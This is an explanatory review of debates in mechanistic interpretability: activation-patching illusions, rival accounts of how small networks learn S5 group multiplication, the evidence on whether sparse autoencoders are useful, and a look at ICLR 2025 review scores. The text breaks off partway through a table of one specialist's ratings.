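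The critics also objected that the patch pushes activations outside their normal range. It produces (3, 2, 1), which no input to the toy network can produce because h₂ is always zero without patching. But patching the sound direction also produces activations that no input can, since it gives (1, 0, 5) and h₁ and h₃ are always equal without patching. Unusual activations are therefore a reason to investigate how a patch works, but they don't prove that it is misleading.

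Wang and Veitch successfully edited randomly chosen heads, which supports the practical warning in a different setting. As in the MLP layer with random weights, a search for an effective intervention could succeed in a place with no special role.

### What changed before the ICLR version

The argument first appeared in a LessWrong post in 2023, followed by the preprint that November. The preprint thanked Geiger, who was not an author, for help with writing parts of it and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), lists him as an author, but its acknowledgments still thank him for discussions, so he was probably added late.

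The title, the word "illusion" and the main results stayed the same, but the claims became somewhat narrower:

- The preprint's abstract said that changing a model's behavior and finding the features behind it are aims that "diverge". The ICLR abstract blames "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.
- The introduction now says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. This resembles the reply's objection to the experiment on facts, although the preprint had already discussed overfitting in an appendix.
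- The three-unit network moved to an appendix, and the long discussion of why the effect counts as an illusion is no longer in the main text. The authors may have cut these to fit the page limit.

The abstract of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also differs between versions. The one on the NeurIPS 2023 website lacks the statement, found in the preprint and the ICLR paper, that the findings do not make subspace patching "intrinsically unfit for interpretability". ICLR's listing refers to the location of the "ground truth feature", while the published paper has only "a feature". The published paper's more cautious wording fits the preprint's caveat that a true mechanistic explanation is hard to define.

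It is unclear how much of this came from the referees. The authors thanked them for helpful feedback without describing it, and Geiger had been pressing for changes since before the preprint. The review also missed a confusing error in the caption of the ICLR paper's main results table, which says that higher logit scores mean a less successful patch and that 100 percent means no change. The paper's text and the preprint's caption correctly say the opposite.

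The reply apparently stayed a preprint and never went through peer review. Makelov, Lange and Nanda commented on a draft, so it had some expert scrutiny, but the mistake about rescaling remained. A referee who worked through the example might have caught it. The main text of the ICLR paper doesn't mention the reply, so people who read only the conference version see a more careful critique but not the arguments against it. Distill, by contrast, printed objections and answers together in its discussion of adversarial examples.

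Despite being on opposite sides of the dispute, Nanda and Geiger both co-wrote the 2025 survey of open problems with Sharkey and others.

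## Three papers on how networks learn group multiplication

Nanda was also involved in a disagreement about much smaller networks. In 2023, ICML accepted a paper by Nanda and two others on how these networks multiply the elements of a mathematical group. In 2024, it accepted a paper by another team that trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. A paper at ICLR 2025 then argued that each team had described part of one mechanism.

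### Groups, representations and cosets

There are six ways to rearrange three cards in a row, A, B and C, counting the one that changes nothing. In mathematics, multiplying two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and the result is always one of the six. For example, swapping the cards in positions 1 and 2 turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping those in positions 2 and 3 gives BCA. The six form a **group** because each also has a rearrangement that undoes it. Unlike in addition, the order matters, so doing the same two swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

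Both ICML papers cover S5, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects. The network is given two rearrangements and must output their product, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Numbers added as on a clock also form a group, so modular addition is a special case of group multiplication.

A **representation** assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. The simplest one for three cards has a row for each new position and a column for each old one. These are the two swaps, with the earlier one on the right, and their product:

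```
1 0 0     0 1 0     0 1 0
0 0 1  ×  1 0 0  =  0 0 1
0 1 0     0 0 1     1 0 0
```

The first row of the product has its 1 in the second column, so position 1 now holds card B. The other two rows show that positions 2 and 3 hold C and A. A matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the number of cards that stay in place, so it is largest for the rearrangement that changes nothing.

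A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two rearrangements that leave C last, ABC and BAC. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same rearrangement gives a **coset**. Depending on the order of multiplication, the cosets of this subgroup sort the six rearrangements by C's position or by which card is last. For example, one coset consists of CAB and CBA, which both put C first.

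### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, wanted to know whether different networks learn the same solution to similar tasks. They proposed that a network multiplies two group elements, a and b, in three steps:

1. It converts them into representation matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

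If c is the right answer, undoing it puts everything back where it started, so the trace is as large as possible. With the card matrices, the score is the number of cards that c puts in the right position. If the right answer is BCA, then BCA scores 3 and BAC scores 1.

Their main network had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. It learned S5 and relied on two representations. The "standard" representation is a more compact version of the card matrices, with four rows instead of five. The "sign" representation is 1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

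The scores predicted from these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's output. When the researchers replaced the output with this prediction, the network's loss fell by 70 percent. The weights that encode the inputs consisted almost entirely of entries from these matrices, and the researchers could reconstruct ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden neurons. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the standard ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (4.8). Removing the parts that corresponded to a and b separately made no difference.

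Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups and two network designs, with four training runs for each combination. The networks used different representations from run to run, which the researchers took as evidence that a general method recurs but its details vary. They did not explain how the neurons in the S5 network multiplied the matrices. They showed only that the neurons contained the product, which is weaker evidence.

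### The case for cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects. They concluded that each neuron helps to rule out one coset and that the network outputs the answer that remains, rather than multiplying matrices.

With three cards, one neuron might detect whether the product of two rearrangements puts card A in position 1. This happens when the first rearrangement moves A to the position from which the second takes the card for position 1. Suppose the neuron assigns the three positions the values 1, 2 and 4. It adds the value of the position A moved to and subtracts the value of the position the second rearrangement takes from, so a match gives zero.

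In the earlier example, the first swap moves A to position 2 and the second leaves position 1 alone. The sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so A does not end up first. But the neuron applies a rule called ReLU, which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A positive output therefore means the product is outside the neuron's coset, while an output of zero leaves both possibilities open. Stander and colleagues found that networks compensate by using several neurons for each coset, typically about four. S5 has 25 cosets of this kind, one for each object and position, and together they identify the product.

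To test this, the team searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the one that best explained each neuron's activity. More than 99.2 percent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, but this is weak evidence because there were so few of them to remove. The team also changed the networks in ways that should either damage a coset mechanism or leave it intact, and the results matched the team's predictions.

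### Why the same evidence fit both explanations

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence was also consistent with the network using cosets. An entry of a card matrix is 1 exactly when a certain card ends up in a certain position, so the 25 entries of a five-card matrix contain the same information as membership in the 25 cosets. A researcher who can tell from the hidden neurons which cosets contain the product can therefore reconstruct its matrix, even if the network never multiplied any matrices.

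The output has the same ambiguity. The trace is the number of positions where a possible answer agrees with the right one, which equals the number of these cosets that the two share. So a network that scored answers by counting shared cosets would produce the output that the matrix explanation predicts. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection. They also noted that the two explanations aren't equivalent, because S5 has seven basic representations, from which all its others are built, but far more subgroups.

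But their own interventions could not settle the matter either. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. (Wilson Wu, the lead author, is not the Wu of the patching dispute.) Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one that contains only zero, so a network cannot solve the task with cosets. These are the average accuracies over 128 networks for each task:

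| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights that encode the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the first input's encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

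Every change had a similar effect in both groups. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, which the matrix explanation does not predict, and Stander and colleagues had considered this result especially telling. But the loss also fell in the modulo 53 networks. Different results from these interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the actual results did little to confirm it.

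### One mechanism behind both descriptions

Wu and colleagues found that the representation matrices in these networks permute a small set of vectors. The standard representation of S5 has five such vectors, one for each object that S5 permutes. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of these vectors, and all these neurons use the same values for the positions. Each neuron's input weights determine its output weights.

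With three cards, this gives nine neurons, one for each card and position. If they all use the values 1, 2 and 4 from the earlier example, three of them fire for that pair of swaps. The neuron for "A first" outputs 1, "C first" outputs 3 and "C last" outputs 2. Each counts against every answer that fits its description:

| Possible answer | Neurons that count against it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BCA (correct) | None | 0 |
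| ACB | A first | −1 |
| BAC | C last | −2 |
| ABC | A first, C last | −3 |
| CAB | C first | −3 |
| CBA | C first | −3 |

The shared values guarantee that the network picks the right answer. For any wrong answer, the three relevant neurons' sums add up to zero before ReLU, because each position's value is added once and subtracted once. The sums are not all zero, so at least one is positive and counts against the answer. If each neuron had its own values, all three sums could be negative, and nothing would count against that answer. The coset explanation does not include this sharing, so it cannot explain why the network is always right.

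Both earlier teams had still described the individual neurons correctly. In the new account, each neuron's weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues also explained how the neurons work together.

Their account also explains a puzzling result from the 2023 paper. S5 has two basic representations with four-by-four matrices, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

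### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Jason Gross, a co-author, had developed the approach with others. The obvious way to establish a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, but a good explanation should make some of that work unnecessary.

In the three-card example, the right answer beats its closest rival by 1. Changing the inputs only reassigns the same six scores to different answers, so this margin is the same for all 36 pairs of inputs. Anyone who knows this can check one pair instead of 36. For a trained network, whose weights fit the explanation only approximately, the proof has four steps:

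1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and is as close as possible to the real one.
2. Calculate the margin by which its right answer beats the closest rival.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is large enough to survive that difference.

Suppose the margin is 6 and no score differs by more than 2. Even if the right answer lost 2 points and its rival gained 2, the right answer would still lead by 2. If scores could differ by 4, the proof would guarantee nothing for that input, even if the real network answered correctly.

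If an explanation is incomplete, either the proof is longer because more cases need checking, or the bound is lower because the proof must use the worst case for whatever is left unexplained. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the third step measures how far the real network is from the idealized one.

The researchers trained 100 networks on S5. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed that the networks were essentially always right. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but its bound was zero for most of the others, and the average was 50.4 percent. In theory, the time saved grows with the size of the group, because brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the number of elements, while the proof takes time proportional to the square.

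Many of the proofs failed because the network's neurons did not share the same values or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues discovered these problems through the failed proofs. The average bound was 91.7 percent among the 55 networks with neither problem. The researchers therefore claimed to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 fit both earlier descriptions of individual neurons.

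The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. The researchers could not get a useful bound from the matrix explanation either, which leaves the multiplication step unexplained. These results show that both explanations were incomplete, but they are not strong evidence that either was wrong. Wu and colleagues wrote the coset proof themselves and conceded that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A proof by Stander and colleagues might have done better.

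### What referees could have asked for

Both ICML papers claimed more than they had established. The abstract of *A Toy Model of Universality* says that its algorithm can "completely characterize" what networks learn on this task, and Stander and colleagues write in their abstract that they "completely reverse engineer" the networks. Referees could have challenged either claim with a modest request, asking Chughtai and colleagues to explain how the neurons multiply matrices, or Stander and colleagues to repeat their interventions on a network that could not use cosets. Such networks are small and quick to train, and those trained on modular addition were already the field's best-known example.

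It is unclear whether the coset paper's referees asked for a comparison with the earlier paper. Its authors had reason to include one anyway, since they presented their disagreement with the earlier paper as a warning about interpretability research and mentioned it in the abstract. They had also discussed the project with Chughtai and thanked Nanda for urging them not to hold back.

Wu and colleagues first wrote that their description "unifies" the earlier explanations, but the published abstract of their ICLR paper more modestly calls it "a step towards unifying" them. They also changed the title to *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They thanked the anonymous reviewers for making the paper clearer, so the reviewers may have prompted the new wording.

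A similar dispute about modular addition may have had the same outcome. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* concluded that the supposedly competing "clock" and "pizza" circuits are versions of one mechanism. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) opens with the group multiplication papers to argue that the field needs a way to keep reviewing work after publication.

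Proofs of accuracy will be much harder to use on larger models. The S5 task has a known right answer for every input, and checking every input by brute force takes about two seconds, so nobody needed a proof to measure these networks' accuracy. A proof would be more valuable for a language model, which nobody can run on every possible input. But most text has no single correct next word, so researchers would first have to choose another property to prove. They would also need an idealized model that stays close to the real one, which Wu and colleagues achieved for only about half of their single-hidden-layer networks.

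## Sparse autoencoders: conference papers, critical tests and replies

Starting in 2023, sparse autoencoders became one of the most popular methods for studying language models. Researchers published this work on a company website, in forum posts, at workshops and at main conferences, so colleagues, anonymous referees and forum users could all judge the method.

### What the training rewards

In the original version of a sparse autoencoder, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the feature values:

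‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The penalty affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose an activation is (3, 4). Features that match single neurons need values of 3 and 4, a total of 7. One feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct the same activation with a value of 5, so training favors it if such activations are common.

The penalty also shrinks feature values. With λ = 1, the best value for that feature is 4.5 rather than 5, because the reduction adds 0.25 to the squared error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. Many later variants changed the penalty. JumpReLU autoencoders penalize the number of active features rather than the sum of their values, and TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active. Researchers mostly compared such variants by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, which doesn't show whether the features are useful.

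### The self-published papers and the refereed one

Anthropic published its first main paper on sparse autoencoders in October 2023 on its own site, which has no independent editor. The paper was about a one-layer transformer. The second, in May 2024, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In its best-known demonstration, researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which steered the model's answers toward the bridge.

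Refereed work on sparse autoencoders began with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023). They released a preprint in September 2023, announced it on the Alignment Forum and presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop. ICLR then accepted the paper as a poster for 2024, listing it under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues.

They studied two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe the text that activated it, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one layer scored from −0.11 (described as "actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (described as the number 5 and some names).

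On average, the features scored much higher than single neurons, random directions, and the components found by PCA and ICA, two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 the features scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they showed minimal improvement. In a second test, on sentences like the ones about Mary and John, the group needed to patch fewer autoencoder features than PCA components to change the model's predictions.

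ICLR's referees had several baselines to consider, but these were already in the preprint, so they were not added in response to review. Other researchers could also rerun the experiments, but not those on Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither team had to show that its features helped with a practical task.

A critic complained in *EIS XIII* (2024) that Anthropic's second paper oversold its results with general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The paper also left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset used to examine it. According to the critic, peer review normally reduces such problems. A referee could easily have asked for the missing citation. But review might not have made Anthropic's claims much more modest,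 since ICLR accepted a paper with "highly interpretable" in its title despite the weak results in later layers.

In April 2024, Anthropic posted results on how to scale sparse autoencoders in an informal update. That June, Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI covered the same subject in a full paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which introduced the TopK version for language models. ICLR accepted it as an oral presentation in 2025.

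### AxBench: can the features steer a model?

Steering a model means pushing its output toward a concept, such as baseball, while it still answers the user's request. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods in *AxBench*, using two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts per task. The group included Zhengxuan Wu and Geiger, who had defended subspace patching against criticism from Makelov and colleagues.

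A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. One that follows the instruction perfectly but ignores the concept gets 0, so a method cannot compensate for failing one test by doing well on the others. These are the average scores for two layers of the larger model:

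| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction per concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. Researchers average the activations for text with a concept, subtract the average for text without it, and use the result as a direction. It outscored the autoencoder at steering and was among the best methods at the benchmark's other task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. Wu and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

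Most of the rival methods learn from examples of each concept, while an autoencoder is trained without labels, so its features have to be described afterward. The benchmark took these descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts machine-written ones. If a description was wrong, the autoencoder would score poorly for failing to steer toward a concept that its feature never represented. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, but prompting outperformed it too.

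### The probing study: do the features help classifiers?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on probing, where they expected the method to do well. If a few of an autoencoder's features capture the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on only those features should be less easily misled than one trained on all the activations, especially when data are scarce or unreliable.

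They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, first choosing from only the baselines and then from the baselines plus autoencoder probes. The difference between the two results shows how much a researcher would gain by adding autoencoder probes.

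With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. On average, the probes also gave no advantage when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase.

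The study also explains why an earlier Anthropic result was more favorable to autoencoders. In a self-published update in October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent once they added a baseline that could also draw on the whole text. Anthropic had given its baseline access to the whole text, but in a way that worked poorly. Its result might still hold on its own dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have.

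The two lead authors described several such reversals in a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results kept disappearing when they tried harder to find a good baseline. One apparent advantage partly held up. An autoencoder feature helped them discover that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the feature was more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

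One commenter objected that the study used the same layer for every dataset. If a model represents a concept clearly only in some other layer, even a perfect autoencoder at the chosen layer would fail, while an ordinary probe could still succeed by combining many weak clues. The reply was that this was a "fair point" but unlikely to make a big difference.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in the method and released Gemma Scope, the set of autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used on Gemma. In a 2025 forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the company's interpretability team was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

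In their main experiment, they trained probes to detect harmful requests on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the new prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Ordinary linear probes scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

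The autoencoders did help the team notice that all the questions in an early version of the data were harmless, so a probe could succeed by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before training the final probes. The fix also helped the linear probes, so the comparison somewhat understates the autoencoders' value.

Smith and colleagues said this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited the failures found by Wu, Kantamneni and others, and known defects of the features. They speculated that the field was "over-invested" in the method. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the probing study and the post, so these sources are not fully independent.

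The team chose a forum because it did not consider the material a good fit for a paper. Google DeepMind had used the same forum in April 2024 for replications and negative results that did not meet its standard for a paper. The explanation of why the team changed its plans would have been of little use to a conference, but it was probably the most useful part for other researchers deciding what to work on. The forum's editors also promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results.

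No referee had checked the write-up, and it still contained a "TODO" note to add a cross-reference. Readers did some of that checking in the comments. One corrected a figure caption, and another questioned whether the team's new training penalty had a principled basis. The team agreed that the penalty might target the wrong thing.

The most substantial objection came from Sam Marks, who had used autoencoder features to remove gender bias from a classifier. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalize better, so the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. If so, the failure is more evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about autoencoders. One of the post's authors replied that such a large gap still suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right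 concepts. Marks later granted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts "probably do have a big update to make".

Marks's argument limits what the probing results can show about the method's original purpose, which was to discover concepts that nobody had thought to look for. But many researchers had also expected the features to be useful for practical tasks, and the results are strong evidence against that expectation.

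### The replies: choosing better features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that detects a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output.

They measured the second ability with an output score. They listed the 20 words that a feature's direction most directly promotes, then strengthened the feature while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and checked how probable the highest-ranked of those words became. One feature that responded to "primary" had an output score near zero, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" scored 0.81, and strengthening it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

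On AxBench's concepts, they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, selected features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues described this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but their own rerun without feature selection had already scored higher than AxBench's published result. Compared with that rerun, selecting features raised the score by 86 percent in layer 20 and only 21 percent in layer 31. They suggested that the rerun scored higher because of different instructions or an unstable judge. If so, the benchmark is too noisy for small differences between methods to be reliable.

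Their preprint also says that the selected features reached 90.7 percent of the best method's score in layer 20, but that percentage is relative to LoRA's 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, and the selected features reached 86.7 percent of that score and about half of prompting's. The comparison also favors the autoencoder because each concept in the benchmark is paired with one feature. Removing a weak feature therefore removes its concept from the autoencoder's average, while the other methods' averages still include every concept. The output score helps users avoid bad features, but steering toward a discarded concept still requires another method.

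EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, published the paper in November 2025. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) presented what they called a partial rebuttal of AxBench, focusing on the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions, and looked for features that were active on posts with a certain tag, such as "baseball". After filtering, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. They said AxBench had used one strength for all features.

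With these labels, the autoencoder came close to LoRA's score on several forums. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores also rose, possibly because the new labels were simpler. Most of the autoencoder's gain remained when Jørgensen and Hansen left out Arad and colleagues' output score, which suggests that poor labels had been a large part of the problem. But their procedure needs a labeled dataset, and autoencoders had been attractive partly because they don't need one. Jørgensen and Hansen also described steering as "controlled damage" to a model and considered it more useful for checking a feature's label than for products.

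Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, mentioned the rebuttal in *Methodological disaster zone*, a blog post that covers the dispute in rap verse. The technical disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Both replies show that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen features can do, but neither changes its main ranking, in which prompting is well ahead.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

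Researchers are still working on how to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked features does not reliably improve steering, because some have little effect or steer the model in the wrong direction. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) proposes using a feature's geometry to predict whether it will steer the model.

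A more basic doubt is whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, appeared at ICLR 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen cite it as a reason not to treat any one set of features as complete.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026) treats recoverability, interpretability and utility as separate questions. This is sensible because the early papers mostly offered evidence of interpretability, which many readers took as evidence of the other two. The survey cites studies that use sparse autoencoders to filter training data, search documents and make models forget information, so the method is still in use. It now looks most useful for generating hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. But most of the evidence for and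 against the method comes from the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and better ones could change this assessment.

### Did conferences check too late?

Conferences seem to have accepted one sparse autoencoder variant after another before anyone checked whether the method was useful, and then to have published the checks.

| Work | First public | Refereed venue |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | ICLR 2024, poster |
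| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | ICLR 2025, oral |
| AxBench | January 2025 | ICML 2025, spotlight |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | ICML 2025 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025 | None (forum post) |
| Arad and colleagues | May 2025 | EMNLP 2025 |

The dates partly support the first reading. ICLR accepted the paper on the original method about a year before ICML accepted the two critical studies. ICLR also gave the paper on scaling the method one of its few oral presentations. When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two earlier studies in which autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task. They also tested eight autoencoder variants released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the newer ones.

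But these variants came mainly from outside conferences. The original and one update appeared on Anthropic's website, and another variant appeared on LessWrong, so researchers could adopt them without waiting for peer review.

The second reading is also largely right, although ICML published most of the checks. ICML made AxBench a spotlight and accepted SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 autoencoders, as a poster. AxBench offered a new benchmark and a new method, which conferences usually like, so the probing study is better evidence that ICML valued careful testing. Its main result was negative, and it had no winning new method.

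This correction began outside peer review, however, and much of it came from people who had built the method. Rajamanoharan had led the work on two of the eight variants, and Nanda had already given an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders: Assessing the evidence*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. The referees of the early papers could have asked for a comparison with a linear probe, which takes little compute to train. They had some excuse for not asking, because those papers claimed that the features were interpretable, and a probe's accuracy would not have settled whether they were.

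## Rejected papers and reviewers from outside the field

Some interpretability researchers complain that conference referees do not know the field well enough to judge it. ICLR 2025 offers a way to examine this, because ICLR publishes the scores of both rejected and accepted papers. Alice Rigg, an interpretability researcher, skimmed about 4,000 titles submitted that year and listed the relevant papers in a public spreadsheet, with the referees' scores next to Rigg's own ratings and comments.

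### Split scores

On ICLR's scale, a 3 is a vote to reject and an 8 is a vote to accept. Of the first 97 papers in the spreadsheet, 86 have scores and are, in Rigg's judgment, about interpretability. For 19 of those 86 (22 percent), one referee gave a 3 or lower and another gave an 8 or higher. Referees in other fields may disagree just as often, so this does not show that disagreement is unusually common in interpretability.

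The 86 papers averaged 4.9. The average for all ICLR submissions that year was 5.12, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Statistics*. Part of this small gap may exist because the spreadsheet seems to record scores from before the end of the discussion, when reviewers often raise them. The averages are therefore little evidence that reviewers from outside the field score all of its papers lower. These reviewers could still misjudge individual papers, in either direction.

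Several of the papers with split scores ended up at major conferences, including these four:

| Paper | ICLR 2025 scores | Average | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | 3, 8, 5, 3 | 4.75 | ICML 2025, poster |
| *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* | 3, 8, 6, 6 | 5.75 | ICML 2025, poster |
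| *A is for Absorption* | 8, 3, 8, 6 | 6.25 | NeurIPS 2025, oral |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | 3, 10, 8, 8, 10 | 7.8 | ICLR 2025, oral |

ICLR chose the OpenAI paper by Gao and colleagues for a talk even though one referee gave it a 3 and never raised that score. Another referee later raised an 8 to a 10. A single unconvinced referee cannot block a paper if the others are enthusiastic and the area chair agrees with them.

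ICLR cannot have published the other three, because ICML and NeurIPS do not take papers already published at another archival conference. Either ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them. *A is for Absorption* is the most striking case, because its average review score was slightly above the 6.23 that Paper Copilot gives for ICLR's accepted posters. However, ICLR does not decide by average score alone, and that year it accepted a paper with an average of 3.7 and rejected one with 7.5.

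*A is for Absorption* describes a defect in sparse autoencoders. Suppose one feature represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". Both should activate on "short", but the autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by building "starts with S" into the feature for "short". If the two directions are perpendicular and each needs a value of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features and √2, or about 1.41, with a single combined feature. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", and a researcher who trusts its label will be misled.

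In December 2025, this paper was one of the talks in NeurIPS's *Oral 4A Language Model 2* session, more than a year after it was submitted to ICLR. Two of its four ICLR referees had scored it 8, so half of them saw its value, though a specialist could fairly say that ICLR missed an important result about a popular method.

The authors had less time to revise the two ICML papers. ICLR announced its decisions on January 22, 2025, and ICML (2025) set its full-paper deadline for January 30. The authors had seen their ICLR reviews in November, so they could have revised earlier. Still, the quick turnaround suggests that the difference was partly due to luck in the choice of referees.

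### One specialist's ratings

If referees misjudge papers because they are outsiders, an insider's ratings should differ from theirs, and Rigg's do. Rigg gave a number to 36 of the first 97 papers. The correlation between those numbers and the referees' averages is only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. These are three of the sharpest differences:

| Paper | Referees' average | Rigg's rating or comment |
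|---|---|---|
| *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* | 3.5 | 2.9 out of 3 |
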